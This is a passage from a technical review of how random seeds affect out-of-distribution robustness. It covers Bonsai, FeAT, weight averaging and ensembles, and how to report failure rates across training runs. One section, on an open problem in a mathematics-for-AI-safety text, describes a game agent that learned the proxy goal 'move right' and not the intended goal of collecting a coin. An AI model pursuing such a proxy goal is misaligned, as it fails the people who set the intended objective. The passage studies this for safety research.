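| IGA | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
| Fishr | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.8 |
| CLOvE | 67.1 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |
| ERM | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

Average accuracy rose only slightly for the methods that already did well after ERM, by one point for IRMv1 and by less for V-REx. The larger benefit was consistency between methods. After ERM, IGA scored 50.7% and V-REx 69.3%, whereas on frozen Bonsai features all six invariance methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4%. Bonsai also removed the need to guess how long the ERM phase should last, although Zhang and colleagues still chose the other settings by accuracy on the test environment.

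Freezing the body raised accuracy for four of the six methods, most clearly for IRMv1. A network that is free to change its features can drift back towards colour, as networks did even when they started from the correct solution. Freezing leaves training only 391 numbers to adjust instead of about 306,000, and it prevents training from creating new colour features. SD still drifted during longer training even with the body frozen, because its penalty on large outputs pulls the classifier away from the correct solution.

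Keeping several features is also safer than relying on one. Predict then Interpolate, a method that searches for the second-easiest feature, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST but only 51.0% on the version in which the digit is more predictive than the colour. The six invariance methods scored between 71.9% and 84.0% on that version with frozen Bonsai features.

### Where the gain on Camelyon17 came from

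On Camelyon17, with five seeds and model selection on familiar data, ERM scored 66.6 ± 9.8, while an ERM classifier on frozen features from two Bonsai rounds scored 78.2 ± 2.6. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, chance alone would produce a difference in spread this large only about 2.5% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights from the same Bonsai start, ERM scored 72.8 ± 3.2. The better start therefore accounts for most of the narrowing in spread, while freezing the features accounts for nearly half of the rise in average accuracy. Freezing did not help without the richer features, since IRMv1 on frozen ERM features scored 69.6 ± 10.5.

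On the frozen two-round features, IRMv1 scored 78.0%, V-REx 77.9% and CLOvE 77.8%, all level with plain ERM. The gain on this task therefore came from the representation, not from the invariance penalties. On ColoredMNIST, however, ERM on the frozen features still relied on colour, which was more predictive, and scored only 35.6%.

More rounds can lower the score, as a third round did on Camelyon17, to 72.9 ± 5.3. The three discovery networks scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% alone, so the third had found weaker features, and the final network had to fit them into a representation of the same size. Combining the first two rounds gave a higher score than either network alone, which justifies the distillation step.

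Distillation is itself sensitive to weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the score was 77.8 ± 1.7. With 0.01 it was 75.2 ± 7.8, and most of the reduction in spread was lost. A user could notice this problem without OOD data, because the network with strong decay reproduced only 94.9% of the earlier networks' answers on held-out familiar images, compared with 97.4% for the network with weak decay.

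Bonsai also made tuning easier. After ordinary ERM, the test accuracy of the invariance methods varied erratically as the penalty weight changed. On frozen Bonsai features, it changed much more smoothly, and validation accuracy predicted test accuracy better. Bonsai required ten passes through the data for each discovery round and 20 for distillation, or 40 in total before training the final classifier, compared with ten for ERM.

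### Joining the features of ordinary runs

Bonsai trains its networks to differ, but ordinary runs with different seeds also learn somewhat different features. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested how much these differences alone would help. They trained the same network several times with different seeds, concatenated the features of all the copies, and trained a linear classifier on the combined set.

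Zhang and Bottou argue that nothing in a single training run favours keeping a feature that adds nothing to the network's existing features on the training data, even if it would be valuable elsewhere. Weight decay strengthens the effect. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a network trained with weight decay reached 94.9% accuracy, and one trained without it reached 91.4%. But when Zhang and Bottou reused each network's features for CIFAR-100, a related task with a hundred classes, the network with weight decay reached only 29.2%, compared with 49.7% for the other.

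Another experiment suggests that networks learn useful features and then lose them during training. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of one run with a high learning rate and joined their features. On tasks with very few examples, the joined features did about as well as five separate runs and much better than the best single snapshot.

Joining separately trained networks works better than training one larger network. Four copies of ResNet-50, trained separately on ImageNet and then joined, reached 46.6% accuracy when reused to identify plant and animal species, compared with 41.9% for the same four-part network trained as a whole. In networks trained as a whole, one part accounted for nearly all of the performance.

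The next table compares these methods on Camelyon17, again with five repetitions, selection on familiar data and an ERM classifier. The papers report no individual scores, so the fourth column gives the lowest accuracy that any of the five runs could have had. This follows from the fact that no run can be further than $(n-1)s/\sqrt n$ from the mean of $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$.

| Features | Networks trained | Networks needed in use | Lowest possible run | Accuracy |
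|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ERM run | 1 | 1 | 49% | 66.6 ± 9.8 |
| 2 runs joined | 2 | 2 | 60% | 74.3 ± 8.0 |
| 5 runs joined | 5 | 5 | 70% | 75.0 ± 2.7 |
| 20 runs joined | 20 | 20 | 76% | 76.5 ± 0.5 |
| 20 runs distilled into one | 21 | 1 | 69% | 73.2 ± 2.3 |
| Bonsai, 2 rounds | 3 | 1 | 74% | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| Bonsai, 3 rounds | 4 | 1 | 63% | 72.9 ± 5.3 |

Joining two runs raised average accuracy by almost eight points but hardly narrowed the spread. Joining twenty gave by far the most consistent results, but took twenty times as much compute to train and use. Two Bonsai rounds gave the highest average accuracy with far fewer networks. Distilling ordinary runs into one network lost much of the benefit. Neither joining 20 networks nor using two Bonsai rounds failed badly in any of five runs, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45%.

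### FeAT: adding features without losing old ones

Chen and colleagues objected in 2023 that Bonsai cannot judge its features between rounds, so it may stop too early or go on too long. Their alternative, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps one body $\varphi$ throughout and gives it a new output layer $w_k$ in each round $k$. After a round, it puts the examples the network got wrong into an augmentation set $D^a_k$ and those it got right into a retention set $D^r_k$. The next round minimises

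$$\max_{0\le i<k}L_{D^a_i}(w_k\circ\varphi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{1\le i<k}L_{D^r_i}(w_i\circ\varphi),$$

where $D^a_0$ is the whole training set. The first term pushes the body to learn features that help on earlier mistakes. The second checks that the old output layers still work on the examples they used to classify correctly, so the body cannot discard the features they need. The final output layer is the average of all the $w_k$.

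Including the whole training set in the first term matters because, on only the ColoredMNIST images that a colour-based network misclassifies, colour always predicts the wrong label, so a network could score 100% by reversing the colour rule. To save memory, the experiments used a version that keeps only the latest groups and the most recent previous output layer.

FeAT stops when accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the retention set add up to less than 130%. On ColoredMNIST, the sum was 160% after the second round, when OOD accuracy was 70.6%. After the third round, the network had gone back to using colour, the sum was 128.7%, and OOD accuracy was 10.1%. In the version where the digit is more predictive, the third round was useful and the sum after it was 134.1%. A threshold outside the narrow range between 128.7% and 134.1% would have stopped training at a different round on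 one of the two tasks, so the rule may need retuning on other data.

On ColoredMNIST itself, FeAT features gave higher average accuracy than Bonsai features with six of seven invariance methods, but for five of those six the difference was about half a point or less. With the seventh method, IGA, FeAT was three points lower. IRMv1 scored 70.6 ± 0.7 with FeAT features and 70.3 ± 0.7 with Bonsai features, although FeAT needed 300 passes through the data and Bonsai needed 1,050. FeAT's lead with IRMv1 was larger when the digit was more predictive, with scores of 82.3 ± 1.8 for FeAT and 76.7 ± 4.1 for Bonsai.

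On Camelyon17, Chen and colleagues used ten seeds and selected models on the fourth hospital:

| Final training method | ERM start | Bonsai start | FeAT start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 ± 6.0 | 74.0 ± 5.3 | 77.8 ± 2.5 |
| GroupDRO | 76.1 ± 6.5 | 72.8 ± 5.4 | 80.4 ± 3.3 |
| IRMv1 | 75.7 ± 7.4 | 73.6 ± 6.2 | 78.0 ± 3.1 |
| V-REx | 71.6 ± 7.9 | 76.4 ± 5.3 | 75.1 ± 6.6 |

GroupDRO minimises the loss on the group of examples where the model does worst. With ERM as the final method, FeAT more than halved the standard deviation across runs, which is unlikely to be chance with ten runs each. It also raised average accuracy by 3.5 points, but this result is less certain because the rise is about 1.7 times its standard error. With V-REx as the final method, most of the spread remained after FeAT.

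Bonsai's advantage over ERM disappeared in this comparison. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues trained each Bonsai round for 5,000 steps, whereas ten passes through the data, as in the original work, take about 94,500 steps at the same batch size. Their result is also close to the 74.7 ± 4.3 that Zhang and colleagues got with the same kind of model selection but without freezing the features. At the least, Bonsai's benefit depends on details that a new user could easily get wrong.

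FeAT's gains were uneven on other datasets. With ERM as the final method and three seeds, it raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in a dataset of online comments from 55.5% to 68.1%, but made almost no difference on satellite images or wildlife photographs. On Camelyon17, training took 56 minutes with ERM, 101 with FeAT and 215 with Bonsai. FeAT and Bonsai each used more than twice as much memory as ERM.

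Another test complicates the idea that ERM fails to learn enough features. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer on a random mix of patches from the training and test hospitals. Accuracy rose to 95.1 ± 2.0 with ERM features, 95.2 ± 0.2 with Bonsai and 95.3 ± 0.2 with FeAT. These figures are probably too high for a new hospital, because patches from the same slide can end up in both the training and test parts of the mix. But the ERM features evidently supported an accurate classifier, and data from the training hospitals were not enough to identify which of those features to trust.

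### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several trained networks gives a single network that costs no more to use than one of its members. *Model soups* (2022) applied this to fine-tuned models that shared a pretrained start but had different hyperparameters, instead of keeping the best model and throwing the others away. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, then analysed when it should help on shifted data. For squared error and $M$ runs, they derive

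$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+O(\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all possible runs. The variance measures how much single runs differ from that average, and the covariance measures how much they err in the same direction. $\Delta$ measures how far apart the weights are. Suppose the squared bias is 4, the variance 6 and the covariance 1. A single run then has an expected error of 10, and an average of five runs has an expected error of 6. Adding more runs can't reduce it below 5. If the squared bias were 9, averaging could never reduce the error below 9.

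On the Art images of Office-Home, ERM scored 62.9 ± 1.3 and averaging the weights of 20 runs scored 67.3 ± 0.2, over three repetitions with different data splits. Across five DomainBed image collections, weight averaging raised the average score from 64.6% to 66.8%, about the same as the 67.1% from averaging the 20 networks' predictions. A DomainBed hyperparameter search already trains 20 networks, so weight averaging can require almost no extra training.

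Averaging does little to reduce the error on ColoredMNIST, because every ERM run relies on colour and the error is nearly all bias. In the reversed environment, the runs agreed almost perfectly, but accuracy was only 10.6 ± 0.1% when the weights were averaged and 9.9 ± 0.0% when the predictions were averaged.

Bad runs can also lower the accuracy of an average. At one camera location in TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, single ERM models scored 56.3% and the average of all 20 runs scored 52.2%. Ramé and colleagues also tried adding runs one at a time, starting with the most accurate on familiar data, and keeping only those that did not lower the average's validation accuracy. The resulting average scored 55.6%, recovering most of the loss. But a run that looks normal on familiar data and fails only on OOD data could still be included.

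Weight averaging fails completely if the runs lie in basins separated by a high barrier. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let it compute

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $a=(1,-1)$, the network outputs $x$. Swapping the two units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-1,1)$, which also outputs $x$. Averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two predictions still gives $x$.

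In *R-Drop* (2021), a translation model scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Averaging its weights with those of a model trained from another seed gave a score of 0, while averaging six checkpoints from a single run gave 35.4. Ramé and colleagues therefore require all runs to share an initialisation and use similar hyperparameters. When they broke either condition, the average could do worse than the individual models. Sharing a pretrained start does not guarantee that averaging will work, since the 100 BERT models had one and still split into separate basins.

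Averaging weights within one run avoids the problem and needs hardly any extra computation. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept a running average of the weights from soon after a pretrained start until the end of training. At four TerraIncognita locations, the rank correlation between validation accuracy and OOD accuracy during a run was 0.03 to 0.30 without averaging and 0.52 to 0.90 with it. This makes it easier to choose when to stop a run, but helps little in choosing between runs, because the correlation across independently trained models remained poor.

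### Averaging predictions

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so its members can come from different random starts and different basins. Every member has to process every input, which takes more compute than running one network.

An ensemble makes the more common behaviour more reliable, so it reduces failures only if most single runs succeed. Suppose each run follows either the right rule or the wrong one, and the majority of five runs decides. If 30% of single runs fail, about 16% of ensembles fail, but if 70% of single runs fail, about 84% of ensembles do.

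Ensembles can also remain unstable during training. Arpit and colleagues used six ordinary runs at each TerraIncognita location and found correlations of only 0.08 to 0.59 between validation and OOD accuracy. Averaging the weights within each run raised the correlation at three of the four locations and lowered it at the other. On DomainBed, an ensemble of averaged models scored 68.0%, about four points more than single ERM models.

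The members of an ensemble need not have different initial weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying only the data order or only the initial weights of the language models in an ensemble gave most of the benefit of varying both, and varying data order helped somewhat more. That experiment measured loss rather than OOD accuracy.

For ensembles that mix a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found that the best mixing weight for familiar images was not the best for OOD images. They gave the fine-tuned model more weight on inputs similar to training examples that the pretrained model had got wrong. This raised OOD accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points over a fixed mixture without lowering accuracy on familiar images.

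Work from late 2026 found little gain from averaging the weights of runs that already agree. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged four seeds of a text model that makes each decision in one pass, which changed accuracy by +0.3 points (95% interval −0.6 to +1.3). *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that ranks search results and gained 0.001 and 0.003 on two benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, close to the noise between runs. In both cases one network could replace several without loss, but little variance was left to remove.

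Ensembles are also a useful control for methods said to learn invariant features, because part of such a method's advantage may come from lower variance. *SIFT* (2026) made this comparison for detectors that check whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. It attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to chance differences between runs, and concludes that simple ensembling could provide a substantial part of its invariance method's advantage. Its figures only partly support that conclusion. On the metric it calls MFS, ensembling four seeds of one baseline detector raised the score from 0.47 to 0.52, while a single detector trained with the invariance method scored 0.72.

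## How to test a robustness claim when results depend on the seed

"This method is robust" can mean that a training procedure usually produces robust networks, or that one trained network is robust. The two claims need different evidence. Someone who recommends a procedure needs to know how often its runs fail, so each run is one observation. A hospital that has already chosen a network needs to know how that network behaves, so the observations are test images, image sources and kinds of shift. The results of other seeds matter to the hospital only if it retrains the network.

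Ten training runs on Camelyon17 give ten observations about the training procedure. But all the test patches come from one hospital, so testing a single network gives only one observation about how it performs at new hospitals.

A claim that one network is robust should rest on tests under several kinds of shift. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal values whether its answer is correct. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking of answers and 0 is chance. Probes that averaged over all the words of an answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and probes that used only the last word scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09. Another method scored 0.59 after training on a wide mix of other datasets, about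 the same as on familiar data, but −0.14 after training on just one other dataset from the same task. A researcher who tested only one of these shifts could have called that method robust or useless, depending on the shift. Of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

To estimate a failure rate, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a failure, for example an OOD accuracy below 60%. If runs fail independently with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ runs include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that $n$ successful runs still allow at 95% confidence:

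$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs | Probability of seeing no failure if 10% of runs fail | Highest failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 14% |
| 29 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 59 | 0.002 | 5% |

If a procedure fails one time in ten, three runs, the usual number in this literature, will probably all succeed. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even then, the failure rate remains uncertain, since one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

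*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) turns this arithmetic into a standard for publishing fine-tuning recipes. With a tolerance of 10% and a confidence of 90%, a recipe passes if it has no failures in 22 runs, or at most two in 59. A good recipe can miss this standard through bad luck. One that fails 1% of the time has an 80% chance of passing with 22 runs, but one that fails 5% of the time needs 128 runs for the same chance.

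The publisher has to choose the number of runs before starting. Suppose a recipe fails 10% of the time. If the publisher plans 22 runs, the recipe passes by luck in just under 10% of cases. If the publisher instead adds 16 runs when any of the first 22 fail, and another 14 if that isn't enough, each time applying the bound as if the total had been planned, the recipe passes in about 17% of cases.

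### A comparison based on five runs each

Comparisons of averages have the same problem. On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues got 66.6 ± 9.8 with ERM and 69.1 ± 8.1 with V-REx after an ERM start, where the second figures are standard deviations over five runs. The usual test for means with unequal spreads, Welch's t-test, divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_2-\bar a_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}=\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{9.8^2/5+8.1^2/5}}\approx0.4.$$

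If the two methods had the same true average, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about two out of three such comparisons. The result is therefore no evidence either way on whether V-REx helps. With spreads of this size, a researcher would need about 200 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points.

The classifier on frozen features from two Bonsai rounds scored 78.2 ± 2.6. Compared with ERM, this gives a difference of 11.6 points, a standard error of 4.5 and $t\approx2.6$. How large $t$ must be depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the runs determine the standard error:

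$$\nu=\frac{\big(s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2\big)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}\approx4.6.$$

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five ERM runs, so $\nu$ is only slightly above the 4 degrees of freedom that those runs would give alone. With 4.6 degrees of freedom, $t$ must exceed about 2.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed $t$ is slightly below that, with $p\approx0.055$ and a 95% confidence interval for the improvement from −0.4 to 23.6 points.

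Small choices in the analysis can change whether a borderline result like this one is statistically significant. A t-test that assumes equal spreads has 8 degrees of freedom and gives $p\approx0.03$, although the spreads here are clearly unequal. If the reported standard deviations have $n$ in the denominator, as DomainBed's do, $t$ falls to 2.3. With model selection on the fourth hospital, ERM scored 70.2 ± 8.7 and the Bonsai classifier 78.6 ± 2.6, so $t$ falls to 2.1. The comparison also uses only the best of several Bonsai variants. An improvement is still more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. Running more seeds would resolve this better than changing the test.

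*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated in advance how many seeds such a comparison needs, for two kinds of agent trained by trial and error in a grid world. Detecting a true gap of 20 points in success rate takes 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 5 points takes 43. Evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once reduces the last figure only to 36, because most of the variation is between agents rather than in the evaluation.

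### When runs either succeed or fail outright

A t-test works poorly when the scores fall into a high group and a low group, as they did in several of the experiments on seed spread. Suppose 90% of runs score about 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other 10% score 20%. The true average is 74%, but 59% of five-run samples contain no low-scoring run, and these samples give a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 81%, which excludes the true average.

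When a failed run does appear in the sample, it also increases the spread, which can make the difference between methods statistically insignificant. Four runs at 80% and one at 20% have a mean of 68% and a standard error of 12 points. Compared with a method that scores 80% every time, $t$ is only 1, so the difference is not significant even though one run failed badly.

Counting failures avoids these problems. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the failures between two methods at least as unevenly as observed. With five runs each, the methods differ significantly at the 5% level only if one has at least four more failures than the other. With 20 runs each, five failures against none is a significant difference.

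Another option is to compare the worst run of one method with the best run of the other. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) did this with three seeds per method. On its main accuracy measure, the new method's worst run beat the old method's best run by at least 3 points, and the averages differed by 4 to 5 points. If the methods were equivalent, every run of a method chosen in advance would beat every run of the other 5% of the time, so the ranking alone is modest evidence, but the size of the gap makes the case much stronger. Three runs could still easily miss a rare failure.

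### Separating test-set noise from real differences

One run may score higher than another because its network is better, or because its mistakes happen to fall outside the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found a way to tell these apart by training the same network many times. Let $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ be the share of the $n$ test examples that run $h$ gets wrong, and let $\mathrm{err}_i(h)$ be 1 if it gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. If a mistake on one example told nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of $\mathrm{err}_S$ would be the sum of the examples' own variances divided by $n^2$. Any excess means that some runs are worse in general. Jordan proves that

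$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_i(h)\big)\right)$$

is correct on average as an estimate of how much the runs' error would vary on unlimited data from the same distribution.

For example, suppose a test has 100 questions and half of all runs answer any given question correctly. If each answer is an independent guess, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the formula gives zero for real differences between runs. If half the runs get everything right and the other half get everything wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points, and under the formula all of it counts as real differences. The variance for each question is the same in both cases.

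Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the data. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. It would have been 0.145 if the networks were equally accurate and their mistakes on different test images were independent, so the standard deviation of their true accuracy is only about 0.033 points. Networks in the top quarter on one half of the test set did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

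Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. The test had 1,725 examples.

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80% | 0.21% |
| BERT-large | 2.24% | 2.08% |

Test-set noise contributed about 0.8 points for both BERT-base and BERT-large. It accounted for nearly all the variance in BERT-base but only about a seventh of it in BERT-large. Fine-tuning BERT-base many times and keeping the best run therefore gains almost nothing. Its top 15% of runs on the validation data scored 0.09 points above average on the test data. For BERT-large, keeping the best run gives a better model.

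Under distribution shift, more of the variation turned out to be real. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and applied the formula to five test sets:

| Test images | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034% |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match it | 0.071% |
| ObjectNet | 0.179% |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181% |
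| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257% |

Networks that performed almost identically on images like their training data differed measurably on shifted images. Jordan leaves the cause open. The differences are small in absolute terms and far below the spread on Camelyon17. A network that did well on one shifted test set did not reliably do well on another. Accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were weakly correlated across runs, sharing 14% of their variance, and every other pair of test sets shared less than 1%.

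The same reasoning applies to the ERM runs on Camelyon17. With 85,054 test patches, independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points, so almost all of the observed 9.8 points must come from real differences between the networks. This holds only for the ten slides in the test set. The formula treats test examples as independent draws, but patches from the same slide resemble one another, so we can't use it to estimate how much the networks would differ on new slides from the same hospital.

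For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a formula that predicts the spread without repeated runs. If the average error rate is $\epsilon$ and real differences between runs are negligible, the variance of the test error on $n$ examples is about $\epsilon/(2n)$. At 10% error on 1,000 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A much larger spread is reason to suspect that the runs really differ. The formula assumes that the runs are collectively well calibrated, so that among examples that 30% of runs assign to a class, about 30% belong to it. This assumption may fail on OOD data, where every run can make the same mistake.

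### How selection inflates results

Choosing a setting by its score on the OOD test data and then reporting that score overstates how well the method works. Suppose a researcher tries 20 hyperparameter settings, one run each, and every setting is only as good as ERM on Camelyon17, which averages 66.6% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 20 will be about 85%. If the researcher retrained the winning setting with new seeds, its average would fall back to 66.6%.

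DomainBed's three selection rules show how much the choice matters even when researchers state it openly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the rules to the same hyperparameter searches. These are the average accuracies over the three environments of ColoredMNIST:

| Data used for selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
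| Validation data from the test environment (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is no better than ERM under the first rule, 2 points better under the second and almost 12 points better under the oracle. The oracle result shows that the 20 candidates included a good setting for IRM, but not that someone without test data could have found it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat a method without a selection rule as incomplete, and ask researchers to label oracle results as such.

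"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeated its entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, because one method can beat another just through a luckier hyperparameter search. Rerunning only the winning settings with new seeds takes less compute and removes the inflation that comes from selecting settings for their high scores, but it doesn't measure how much the winning settings would vary if the search were repeated.

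Researchers can also select seeds without meaning to. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap large enough to be published as an improvement. Picard argues that researchers who keep adjusting a model until its score improves are partly searching for a lucky seed, and that peer review adds to the effect by favouring high scores. With the same standard deviation of 0.23 points, 10,000 draws from a normal distribution would also span about 1.8 points, so the extremes are no sign of outlier solutions. Most of a lucky seed's advantage would probably disappear on new test images, given Jordan's results on the same kind of task.

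### When a lucky seed stays lucky

Picking the best network makes sense only if its advantage carries over to new data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this for certified robustness, where a program tries to prove that no change to an input below a given size can alter the network's answer. They trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test inputs the program could certify.

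The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but at one perturbation size the share of certified inputs averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The Mars networks varied less, by 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on the perturbation size. Le and Cao then split the inputs in half and checked whether the networks with the most certified inputs in one half also had the most in the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every perturbation size on MNIST and ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 on the Mars images.

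Jordan's distinction helps explain the contrast. With 100 inputs, independent noise can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The spread on MNIST was far larger, so it had to come mostly from real differences between the networks, which would appear in both halves. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six perturbation sizes, so noise could account for much of it. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well, and 0.311 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars result is therefore weak evidence that real advantages fail to carry over. Both halves also came from the same dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether a seed's advantage persists under distribution shift.

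Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification, because this turns the seed into a hyperparameter tuned on the test data. The objection is right for a claim about a training procedure but weaker for a claim about one network, because a proof that a network is stable around a given input remains valid however many other networks the developer discarded. Only the share of inputs with such a proof must be estimated again on new inputs, because the developer chose the network for its high share on the old ones.

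A survey of 11 papers on certified robustness found that they reported gains of up to 9.85 points without confidence intervals. If single runs in those papers had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the highest among the Mars networks, the difference between one run of each method would have a standard deviation of almost 17 points. The spread may be smaller in those papers because they used other models and datasets, but measuring it would require repeated runs.

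### Predicting the failure rate instead of counting

A theory that predicted the failure rate would make many of these runs unnecessary. In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work in that field, Levine (2026) poses finding such a theory for a small case as an open problem. The problem comes from an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. The agent learned a proxy for the intended goal, moving right, and kept moving right when the coin was elsewhere.

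In Levine's version, the game is one-dimensional, and a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play. The coin lies at the right end except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random initialisations, that the trained network follows the proxy when the two goals require different moves. This probability should depend on $\varepsilon$, the network's width and how the inputs encode the game.

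For linear models, Levine notes, a theorem shows that the feature a model ends up following depends on how the inputs are encoded, not on the initialisation. A variation on the earlier example with two matching inputs shows why. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, the input $x_1$ equals the label, and $x_2$ is always twice as large as $x_1$ in training. Every gradient step then moves the weights along the direction $(1,2)$. The logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so their direction approaches $(1,2)$ from any starting point. On a test input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-2$, the output eventually becomes negative, so every run ends up following $x_2$. The initial weights determine the prediction only in the special case where both inputs have the same size and their contributions cancel.

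Under certain convergence conditions, the standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer as the linear case. For networks of finite width, Levine lists the problem as open for every $\varepsilon$, including zero, even with only two hidden units. In such a small game, 1,000 simulated runs can already estimate any failure rate to within about 3 points. A theorem would also show how the rate changes with width and with the share of informative examples, which nobody can measure in very large networks by repeated training runs. But a result about a one-dimensional game might not extend to those networks.

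### A reporting procedure

The following procedure covers both the claim about a training method and the claim about a single network:

1. Before training, write down the OOD test sets, the score that counts as a failure, the number of runs, and the selection rule with the data it may use.
2. Run the unchanged baseline several times first. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats this as the control condition for every comparison, and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote.
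3. Use separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and any other source of randomness, and combine them in a grid. Repeat one run with every seed unchanged to measure the effect of rounding errors.
4. After selection, train the chosen setting again with new seeds, and publish the OOD score of every run, including those that failed.
5. Report the failure rate with a confidence interval, the worst run, the mean and the standard deviation.
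6. Test the particular network that people will use, on more than one kind of shift.

The grid in the third step is necessary because varying one source at a time can mislead. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard deviation was 0.158 points across runs that differed only in their initial weights and 0.160 across runs in which everything varied. These figures don't show that the initial weights caused nearly all the variation, because multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a long run changed about as many of the final predictions as using entirely new seeds. A grid of five sets of initial weights and four data orders shows whether runs with the same weights end up more alike than runs with different ones.

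The failure-rate calculation assumes independent runs, but runs in the grid that share initial weights may not be independent. If failure depended only on the initial weights, the 20 runs would provide just five independent observations, and seeing no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. If the grid shows that the initial weights affect the results, the researcher should therefore add new sets of weights before adding more data orders.

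*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) is a good example of how to report failed runs. Three of its eight language models did not converge. Their perplexities, a measure of prediction error, were 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the others. The paper lists the results of these three models but excludes them from its main comparisons for this reason alone. That decision was made before the models' interpretability was measured, which matters because the failed models looked more interpretable than the successful ones. Three failures in eight are also evidence of how reliable the procedure is, though the true failure rate could lie anywhere between 9% and 76%.

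*The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for computing confidence intervals around an average. It repeatedly samples the pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and test examples with replacement, and recalculates the result. The spread of the recalculated results reflects all three sources of uncertainty. But resampling can't produce a kind of failure that never occurred in the original runs, so the method doesn't replace the failure-rate bound.

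### What repeated runs cost

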